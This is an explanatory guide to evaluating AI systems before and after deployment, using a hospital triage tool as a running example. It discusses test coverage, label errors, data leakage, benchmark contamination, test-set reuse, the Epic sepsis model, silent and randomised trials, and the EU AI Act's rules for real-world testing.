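Four conditions with two values each (day or night, dry or raining, clear or foggy, with or without a pedestrian) form six pairs. Each pair has four combinations of values, so testers have 24 combinations to cover. If a company tests its car in every combination by day, but at night only in dry, clear weather, its tests miss night with rain and night with fog. They therefore cover 22 of the 24 combinations, or 92%. When conditions are taken three at a time, the same tests cover 25 of 32 combinations, or 78%.

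Five well-chosen tests can cover all 24 pairs in this example, while covering every possible combination of the four conditions takes 16. The difference grows quickly as testers add conditions.

Testers of ordinary software often measure how much of the code their tests run. This reveals little about a neural network, which runs the same code for almost every input. NIST suggests that coverage of the input space may be the only way to judge whether tests of an autonomous system are adequate. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) applies combinatorial measures to predicting how a model trained on one dataset will perform on another. The triage provider could use the same measures to check whether its test set includes, for example, any infants who arrived at night without an interpreter.

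High coverage is a weak guarantee, though. A combination counts as covered after one test, even if the car would fail the next ten in the same conditions. The measure also depends on which conditions somebody chose to list. If nobody thought of low sun shining into the camera, coverage could be 100% without any test of it.

### Are the right answers right?

A carefully drawn sample is of little use if its labels are wrong. Testers score the system's outputs against the labels as the correct answers, and the method that produces them is called the reference standard. Triage has at least three possible reference standards, each with a flaw.

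The cheapest way to label each patient record is to use the urgency category that a nurse assigned at the time, but the test then measures how well the tool imitates nurses, including their mistakes. The provider could instead use the patient's outcome, such as death or admission to intensive care. But a patient with a severe allergic reaction who gets adrenaline within minutes may be home by the evening, and would be labelled non-urgent because the treatment worked. The provider could also ask a panel of doctors to read each record, which is expensive and shows how often doctors disagree.

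When urgent cases are rare, two doctors can agree on almost every record while disagreeing about most of the patients either one calls urgent. Suppose both label the same 1,000 arrivals, and each calls 50 of them urgent. If they agree on 920 non-urgent patients and 20 urgent ones, their overall agreement is 94%, even though the second doctor labels 30 of the first doctor's 50 urgent patients non-urgent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, is only 0.37.

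A few wrong labels can badly distort a test result. In the test on 10,000 arrivals, the tool flagged 465 of 500 urgent patients. If the doctors had wrongly labelled 1% of the 9,500 non-urgent patients as urgent, the test would count another 95 patients as urgent. The tool would flag only about 19 of them, because it flags a fifth of non-urgent patients. Its measured sensitivity would then be 484 out of 595, or 81% instead of 93%, and a good tool would fail the test because of labelling errors.

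Labelling errors can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. If the doctors can see the tool's flags while labelling, they may lean towards agreeing with them. It is better to hide the flags and have two doctors label each case independently, with a third to settle disagreements. The provider should keep the cases on which the first two disagreed, since removing them would make the test easier than real work. It should also report the results for those cases separately.

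Testers should recheck the labels in a random sample of cases where the tool and the label agree, as well as in cases where they disagree. Rechecking only the disagreements, as testers are often tempted to do, corrects the label errors that lower the tool's score but leaves in place those that raise it.

Even the most widely used test sets contain labelling errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten popular datasets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The researchers used software to pick out suspicious labels and asked people to check them. The errors were common enough to affect which of two models scored higher.

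*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found similar problems in a popular exam-style benchmark for language models that covers 57 subjects. It estimated that about 6.5% of the benchmark's questions contained errors, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined. Once models answer more than 90% of questions correctly, such errors can account for much of the gap between their scores and a perfect score. An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one subject, so the triage provider should check its labels separately for infants and other important groups.

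### Synthetic test data

If infants' records are scarce and sensitive, the provider could use synthetic data, which are records generated by a program, usually after it has learned patterns from real ones. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard point out that synthetic data can be "representative" in different senses. Some developers try to copy the real distribution, while others deliberately depart from it. For example, one set of synthetic biographies was more evenly balanced by gender and nationality than the real collection it was based on.

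Studies that compared synthetic test data with real data have had mixed results. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) trained a generator on real test data and used its output to estimate how well models worked for small groups. Their estimates were more accurate than those from the few real cases alone. This is plausible because a generator can use what small groups have in common with larger ones, but for the same reason it could go wrong where a small group differs. If infants with meningitis show unusual signs that the few real records do not contain, the generator cannot learn them.

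*Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) examines test cases written by language models for three kinds of text task. The synthetic tests predicted performance well on a simple task, working out what a user wants, but poorly on a harder one, finding names in text. Smaller models were also biased towards data they had generated themselves. A provider that uses a language model to read complaints should therefore avoid using the same model to write the test complaints.

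The provider can check its generator on a group for which it has plenty of real records. Suppose the tool's sensitivity is 94% on synthetic patients over 65 but only 88% on real ones. The generator is producing cases that are easier to detect than real ones, so the provider has no reason to trust the synthetic infants it produces. A close match would be encouraging but would not prove that the synthetic infants are realistic. Synthetic cases are most useful for finding failures, which testers can then look for in real records. The provider should rely on real patients for the acceptance threshold, even if this means asking more hospitals for records.

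## How is test data kept separate from training data?

Records from more hospitals will improve the triage tool's test only if nobody used them to build the tool. A model can memorise individual cases, so it may do much better on patients from its training set than on new ones. Leakage occurs when information from the test set, or information that is unavailable in real use, reaches the model during development. This can happen even when the test records are kept in a separate folder.

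### Routes of leakage

Duplicate records are the simplest way for the same data to end up in both the training and test sets. When two hospitals merge their databases, one patient arrival may appear twice under different record numbers, and a random split can put one copy in each set. Published datasets contain duplicates too. *ReuScope* (2026), an audit of a public collection of images from cameras that patients swallow, found exact duplicate files, as well as images from the same source video. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a review of AI for fungal skin infections, found that five of 33 studies reused images from the same institution's other publications without disclosing it. In one group of studies, the training and test images overlapped.

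Leakage can also occur when one person's records are split between the training and test sets. Someone with asthma who visits the emergency department six times will probably describe the problem in similar words each time. If four visits are in the training set and two in the test set, the tool may do well by recognising the wording. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study of tissue images that made this mistake. The researchers claimed their model could predict gene mutations in new patients, but they tested it on patients from the training set.

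Developers often prepare their data before splitting it, which can also cause leakage. Suppose the provider puts five copies of each infant's record into the data, to give infants more weight in training, and then randomly moves a fifth of all records to the test set. About two thirds of the infants will have copies in both the training set and the test set. Leakage can be harder to see when developers fill in missing ages with an average from all the records, or use all the records to choose the model's inputs.

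Some inputs reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs to treat it. In the triage data, a bed number could have the same effect if nurses send the sickest patients to beds 1 to 4. The tool would score very well on past records, but it would not have this information at the reception desk, where patients have not yet been assigned a bed.

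Later data can also help a model "predict" earlier events. Suppose dozens of people fall seriously ill after eating at one restaurant, and a random split puts half of them in the training set. The model learns that the restaurant's name signals an urgent case, then correctly flags the other half in testing. In real use, the first patients would have arrived before anyone could train the model on data from the outbreak.

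### How much leakage matters

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers that reported errors in research using machine learning. The papers identified leakage in all 17 fields they covered, affecting 294 studies. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals do not show what share of all research has the problem, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for papers that reported errors. They regard their count as a lower bound, partly because most of those papers did not check the studies' code.

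Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined attempts to predict civil wars to see whether leakage changes conclusions. They found 12 studies that tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four claimed that complex models predicted civil war better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Leakage appeared in all four and in none of the other eight. One had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and one had used inputs that stood in for the outcome.

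After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the studies. In the fourth, their advantage in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Top political science journals had published all four, so peer review is weak protection against leakage.

In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of leakage by adding it on purpose. They used brain scans to predict young people's age, reasoning test scores and attention problems. The figures below, from one of their four datasets, are correlations between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

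| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No leakage | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Inputs chosen using all the data | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 20% of participants duplicated | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

The model for attention problems was useless, but leakage made it look moderately good. The model for age was already strong, and its score rose little. A developer therefore can't assume that leakage raises every score by the same small amount, because it inflates the scores of the worst models most. Using all the data to choose inputs also distorted scores least in the largest dataset, which had almost 8,000 participants.

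Other kinds of leakage mattered less. Putting members of one family in both the training and test data raised the correlation by at most 0.02, or 0.04 in a dataset of only twins. Adjusting the scans for differences between participants before splitting the data even lowered the scores. These effects may differ in size for triage records, but the experiment gives a reason to look first for repeated patients and for inputs that somebody chose using the test data.

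Developers can search for identical files, remove inputs one at a time to see whether the score drops sharply, and treat a near-perfect result as a warning sign of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan also offer a 21-question form, which would have caught the errors in all four civil war studies if researchers had filled it in correctly. Measuring the effect of leakage is harder than finding it. *ReuScope* notes that removing a shared source of images also makes the training set smaller and changes its mix of cases, so a lower score afterwards is not due to leakage alone.

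### Splitting by person, site and date

The safest order is to split the data first and prepare it afterwards. Developers calculate averages and choose inputs on the training set alone, then apply the results unchanged to the test set. They also keep all of a person's records in the same set. If hospitals use different patient numbers for the same person, the provider has to match records in some other way, such as by date of birth and postcode.

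Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), who work at the FDA, say in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* that test data should come from different patients and clinical sites than the training data. If developers split one hospital's records at random, both sets reflect the same equipment and practices, so the test underestimates how much results vary at other hospitals. The researchers prefer to split by site, or at least by date.

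*A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* reports on a blind competition to diagnose autism from brain scans. The best entries reached an AUROC of about 0.80 on data that the organisers had kept private. Their AUROC fell to 0.72 on scans from a site that the organisers added after the competition closed.

Suppose the triage provider has records from twenty hospitals for 2022 to 2025. It could train and tune the tool on arrivals at sixteen of them up to the end of 2024, and test it on arrivals at the other four in 2025. It would also remove from the test set anyone who visited one of the sixteen hospitals during the training period. This split closes most of the routes above, but the provider still has to check for inputs such as bed numbers.

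Holding back whole hospitals makes the result less precise. With the intracluster correlation of 0.02 from the earlier example, 1,000 urgent patients from the four hospitals give only about as much precision as 167 independent patients, so the provider may want to hold back more than four hospitals.

The right split also depends on what the provider wants to claim. A hospital that builds a tool only for itself can test it on its own patients who arrive later, including returning patients, because the tool will be used on them too. A provider that sells the tool to other hospitals cannot rely on that result.

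### Using one test set many times

A well-separated test set can still lose its independence through repeated use. Suppose the provider builds 20 versions of the triage tool, each with a true sensitivity of 89%, and tests them all on the same 500 urgent patients. If the versions' errors were independent, the best would score about 91.6% on average by luck, so a tool below the 90% threshold would appear to be above it.

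The problem gets worse if developers use each test result to design the next version, because they gradually fit the tool to the particular patients in the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random numbers in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They created 20,000 imaginary cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, and put half of the cases in a test set. Because the labels were random, no model could predict them for new cases better than a coin toss. The researchers then built a model from 500 measurements that happened to correlate with the label in both halves, and its accuracy on the test set was over 63%.

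Their remedy is a reusable holdout, a test set that developers can consult only through a program. The program compares a model's score on the training set with its score on the test set. If the two are close, it confirms the training score and reveals nothing else. If they are far apart, it gives the test score with random noise added. It stops after a fixed number of these noisy answers. Developers learn so little about individual test cases that they can't easily fit a model to them. In the random-number experiment, the program prevented the overfitting.

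The mathematical guarantee requires a great deal of data. By the formulas in the proof, a provider would need about 41 million test cases to get ten answers within five percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues' experiment worked with much looser settings, but the guarantee did not apply at those settings.

Researchers at the FDA have looked for methods that suit smaller medical datasets, because companies want to update their products without collecting new patient data each time. *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk, 2018) studies the overfitting that can occur when developers test successive versions on one fixed dataset. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), by a team from the FDA and the University of California, San Francisco,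 proposes telling the developer only whether each version passed.

If the developer learns only whether each version passed, there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions and so on, which makes 1,023 possible versions over ten rounds. The simplest way to keep the chance of ever approving a bad one below 5% is to divide the 5% equally among them, so each version would have to pass at a significance level of about 0.005%. Many good versions would fail such a strict test.

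Feng and colleagues relax the rule while keeping the overall protection. When a version passes, later tests can reuse its share of the 5%. Successive versions of a tool also tend to make the same mistakes, so testing another one adds less risk than testing an unrelated model, and the method takes this into account. In their experiments, it approved substantially more of the good versions than earlier methods did.

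### Is reuse as harmful as feared?

Evidence from practice is more reassuring than the theory. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of photographs that researchers had used to test image classifiers for almost a decade. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran old and recent models on them. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

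The drop in accuracy on the new photographs does not fit the pattern expected from overfitting. Later models had benefited from the most tuning on the old test sets, so they should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost less than earlier models. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder, and they could almost exactly reproduce the original ImageNet scores by selecting only the easiest ones.

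Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of harder cases by studying 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test set during the competition, and Kaggle ranks them at the end on a part it has kept secret. In most competitions the two parts were random fractions of the same data, so a gap between the scores would point to overfitting. The researchers found little or no gap, typically less than one percentage point of accuracy even among the best entries.

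Some of the exceptions had very small test sets, such as one with 500 cases, and others had not split their data at random. The triage test has 500 urgent patients but only 40 urgent infants, so developers who keep checking the result for infants could overfit to that group quite quickly. *The Ladder* (2015) explains that Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit and, to some extent, how precise a score they see. The reassuring results therefore come partly from a setting with safeguards, although Roelofs and colleagues doubt that limits on reuse make much difference.

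For a provider with a large test set, reusing it a few times is probably less of a risk than having the same patients in both the training and test data, or having an unrepresentative sample. The provider can still reduce the risk from reuse with little effort by using the test set only on versions it intends to release and logging each use.

### Contamination of pre-trained models

The methods so far assume that the provider controls the training data, but a provider that buys a large language model to process patients' complaints does not. Such models are trained on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and that text may include the test questions and answers. This kind of leakage is called contamination.

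To check whether test data has ended up in the training data, whoever holds the training data can search it for passages from the test, but a simple text search misses paraphrases and translations. Testers without access to the training data can give the model the start of a test item and see whether it supplies the rest. A long, exact continuation is strong evidence that the model has seen the item. Failure to continue the item is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because the model may have learned the answer without being able to recite the text, or its developer may have trained it not to recite.

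Testers can also write new questions and compare models' scores on the new and original sets. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this with GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems modelled on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little difference. As with the photographs of Recht and colleagues, a lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder. GSM1k's writers tried to match the difficulty of the originals, and a drop in only some models is better evidence that training data included the original questions than a drop in all of them.

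Evidence from 2026 is more worrying. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024. In each, a model must fix a real fault in open-source software, and hidden tests check the fix. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

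One clue was that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a particular setting that the problem did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that setting and roughly when the software's developers had introduced it, so the model had information that was not in the question.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. Another model judged how much they revealed, and in cases of strong contamination, a further model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three tested models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a problem's identification number.

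This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the problems. It is weaker evidence of how much that raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples rather than a count of contaminated problems or an estimate of the points gained. Engineers also reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions.

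OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same method had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Scores above 70% are possible because some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that incomplete solutions pass. A benchmark can therefore be fairly free of contamination and still be a poor test.

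### When the supplier's training data is unknown

The triage provider can ask its supplier what data the model was trained on and whether the supplier searched that data for well-known medical tests. The provider can put both questions into the written agreement that the AI Act requires, but the supplier may not know the answers in useful detail. It is therefore safer to assume that any published material could be in the training data, including exam questions, case reports and public sets of patient records.

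The best protection is to test on private hospital records created after the model's training ended, since the model cannot have learned from them. A later version of the model will need newer records. The provider also has to keep test cases from leaking during testing. If it sends them to the supplier's servers, the contract should forbid the supplier to store them for training. OpenAI recommends protecting published tests with passwords and canary strings, which are unusual markers that let developers find test material and remove it from training data. Canary strings work only if developers look for them.

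The provider can also test directly whether the model has memorized published cases. It might change the age and symptoms in a case so that the right answer changes, then check whether the model still gives the old one. It could also include cases whose published answers are known to be wrong. A model that often repeats those wrong answers was probably trained on them. GPT-5.2's success on nearly impossible problems similarly suggested that it had been trained on those problems.

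### Test sets that developers never see

An outside body can prevent many of these problems by sequestering the test set, which means keeping it where developers can't access it. NIST does this when it evaluates face recognition. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs that it does not share with them. NIST publishes error rates for each named algorithm and limits how often a developer can submit a new one. Buyers can compare products tested on the same images.

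The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), an American collection of medical images, makes part of its data available to researchers and withholds the rest. Developers can have an algorithm evaluated on a subset of the withheld images, and a later version on another subset. If the subsets overlap, developers may still slowly learn about the withheld images from their scores. One way to monitor this is to track the load factor, the average number of test subsets each image has appeared in. If five tests each use 2,000 images from a collection of 10,000, the load factor is 1.

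The triage provider could make a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. A university hospital would hold the test records, run the provider's software on them inside its own network, and report sensitivity and specificity overall and for each important group. For minor updates, it might report only a pass or a fail. Patients' records would stay in the hospital, and the provider could supply its software in a form that protects its trade secrets.

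However, secrecy makes faults in the test harder to find. If the hospital has labelled a group of patients wrongly, the provider sees only a low score and cannot inspect the cases behind it. OpenAI found the broken programming problems because its engineers could read them. The hospital should therefore let doctors who do not work for the provider check a sample of the labels before the first test, and release a few of the tool's failures afterwards. It should then remove those cases from the test set, because the developers will have seen them.

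## Do test results before deployment predict performance in use?

Evidence from medicine suggests that a good test can predict a model's average accuracy fairly well, but is a much poorer guide to its results at a particular hospital or its effect on patients. Even a test on records that a hospital has kept secret uses past arrivals. In use, the triage tool has to work from what a receptionist has just typed, often at a hospital that took no part in the test, and it helps only if nurses act on its flags.

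### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

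Epic and the University of Michigan researchers had used different reference standards for sepsis. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model's performance also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

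Epic released a second version in 2022, which each health system can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It beat the first version at all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own tests at three sites had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were about right for a typical hospital. But the four health systems differed a good deal:

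| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis patients, and probably far fewer. The 60% also leaves out some patients, as the last row of the table shows. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, 70% of the sepsis patients remained, and the model gave a usable warning for 60% of those, or about 42% of all sepsis patients.

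These figures may still overstate the model's performance. Doctors could see its alerts, and an alert may prompt them to order blood cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version came into use. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study does not show how well the model works without that adjustment.

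By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first one, four years after the critical study.

### An eye-screening tool in Thai clinics

Google's tool for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, had matched specialists in tests on stored photographs. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the tool at 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor in quality to grade. Good photographs of the retina require a dark room, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken.

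The rejections were a sensible precaution, but each one meant referring the patient to a specialist elsewhere, even if a nurse could see that the eye looked healthy. Some referred patients faced a long journey and a day without pay, and nurses at some clinics discouraged people from taking part. Slow internet connections also delayed results and lengthened queues.

The study shows that the earlier accuracy figures left out a fifth of the photographs and most of the clinic's work. It is not evidence that those figures were false, because it did not measure how often the tool was right about the photographs it accepted.

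### Why results change

The simplest cause is that the new patients or equipment differ from those in the test. The sepsis model did worse at the two university hospitals that treat the most complex cases. Many of their patients developed sepsis after days in hospital, which is harder to predict than sepsis that is already developing when a patient arrives. A representative test set reduces this problem, but it cannot include data from hospitals that adopt the model after testing.

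A model can also learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer at the hospitals in its training data but has little to do with the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of patients had pneumonia in one system and 1% in the other. A network could tell which system an X-ray came from almost perfectly, and guessing "pneumonia" for every patient from the first would have given an AUROC of 0.86. The pneumonia model scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.82 on those from a third. Epic's first sepsis model may have had a related fault, because one of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, which often means a doctor already suspects an infection.

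How people respond to a system's output also affects its performance in use. With the second sepsis model, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. Busy nurses may start to ignore the alerts, and patients would then benefit little from the model's accuracy.

A test may also include many cases unlike those the system will be used for. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.89 for the second version of Epic's model in a Boston health system. But 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Few of them had sepsis, and most were easy to rank below the very ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital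 that wants alerts for patients on its wards.

The timing of predictions has a similar effect. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected, the AUROC again fell to 0.75. Part of the original AUROC had come from predictions made after doctors already suspected sepsis.

Testers can often separate these causes. Suppose the triage tool, which had a sensitivity of 93% in the provider's test, starts work at a hospital where infants make up 20% of urgent patients. The provider follows the first 500 urgent patients:

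| Measurement | Urgent patients |
|---|---:|
| Flagged in the provider's test | 93% |
| Expected here, given the larger share of infants | 90% |
| Flagged here in real use | 86% |
| Seen first by a nurse | 80% |

The mix of ages explains three points of the gap. The provider then reruns the tool on the same patients' records with staff's later corrections, and it flags 90%. The next four points therefore come from the raw entries made at the reception desk, which have missing ages and misspelt complaints. If the tool had still flagged 86% with the corrected records, the provider should have suspected a shortcut or some difference between hospitals other than age. The last six points come from the nurses, who saw 380 of the 430 flagged patients first and noticed 20 of the 70 whom the tool missed. Nurses did not act on the other 50 flags, and retraining the model would not fix that.

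### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live data, but the people making decisions don't see its outputs. Dutta and colleagues evaluated the model this way. The health system trained it on about 250,000 of its own visits from early 2023, then ran it in nine hospitals from March to August 2024. The software stored a new score for every adult patient every 15 minutes, and no clinician saw the scores. The study covered 198,494 visits.

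Doctors could not see the scores, so the model could not influence the diagnoses that the researchers used to judge it. The trial also gave the health system a realistic idea of the workload before it committed to using the model. At a cut-off of 9, the model would have caught 82% of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to assess about nine patients for each true case.

The choice of reference standard again made a large difference. The researchers scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. That range is almost as wide as the range across the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues. A hospital that compares its result with a supplier's should therefore check that both used the same definition.

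A silent trial of the triage tool need not take long. A hospital with 150 arrivals a day sees seven or eight urgent patients daily, so it would take about five weeks to collect the 278 needed for a margin of error of three percentage points. Collecting the 716 needed for a good chance of showing that sensitivity is above 90% would take just over three months.

The provider should decide in advance what to do if the tool flags a patient who is then left waiting. Hiding the flag from staff keeps it from influencing the trial's results, but a reviewer may later find that a flagged patient's stroke went untreated for an hour. As a compromise, the provider could let a doctor outside the department see the flags and step in when a patient is in clear danger, and count those cases separately.

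Silent testing is harder once staff depend on an older system. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals needed alerts from one of them. After the new version took over, the researchers ran the old one in the background so they could compare the two on the same patients.

### Limited release and randomised comparison

A silent trial cannot show how nurses respond to the flags, so the next step is usually a limited release, for instance in one department on weekday mornings, while nurses still check every patient as before. Its main purpose is to find practical faults like those in the Thai clinics, such as a flag that appears on a screen nobody looks at. It is a weak test of benefit, because shorter waits could be due to the tool, a quiet month or the extra attention that comes with any trial.

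Randomisation deals with this by letting chance decide which patients, shifts or hospitals get the tool. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomised patients in an emergency department to test Epic's first sepsis model. For about half of the 598 patients, the record displayed a warning and the software notified a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. So even a model that has done poorly in accuracy tests may help in one setting, although some of the benefit may have come from involving the pharmacist.

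The largest such trial in cancer screening is MASAI, in Sweden, which randomised almost 106,000 women. In one group, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. This makes the 2026 results important, because they showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). The trial is strong evidence for that software in Swedish screening, where radiologists are experienced and the equipment is good.

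Randomised trials need many patients. Suppose nurses without the triage tool see 86% of urgent patients first, and the provider hopes to raise this to 90%. The trial needs about 1,030 urgent patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, which means roughly 41,000 arrivals in total. One hospital with 150 arrivals a day would need nine months to reach that number. The number grows if the provider randomises whole shifts, which may be necessary because a nurse who has worked with the flags may start to judge unflagged patients differently.

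Most AI medical devices in the United States reach hospitals without a trial of this kind. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation, which is consistent with the idea that testing on patients catches faults early but does not prove it. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls, so the type of company may explain part of the pattern.

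### The AI Act's rules for real-world testing

A European provider that wants to test a high-risk system on real patients before launch can use Article 60 of the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, well before the duties that such tests help providers to meet. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* gives the conditions, of which these matter most:

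- The provider submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which must approve it. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- Participants give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted.
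- Qualified people oversee the test, and they must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.
- The provider registers the test and signs an agreement with any hospital or other deployer that takes part.

If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and reduce the danger immediately. If it can't reduce the danger, it must suspend or end the test. The provider is liable for any damage under ordinary liability law, and authorities may inspect without warning. Tacit approval is a weak point, because a test could go ahead without anyone at an understaffed authority having read the plan.

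Mishcon de Reya reproduces the requirement that consent be dated and documented, with a copy for the participant or a legal representative. Consent is difficult to obtain in an emergency department, because patients who are unconscious or have lost their speech to a stroke cannot give it. Suppose 150 of 500 urgent patients are unable to consent, and the tool flags 130 of them and 335 of the other 350. Its sensitivity across all 500 is 93%, but a trial limited to patients who consented would measure 96%. The provider should compare participants with everyone else who arrived, as far as data protection law allows.

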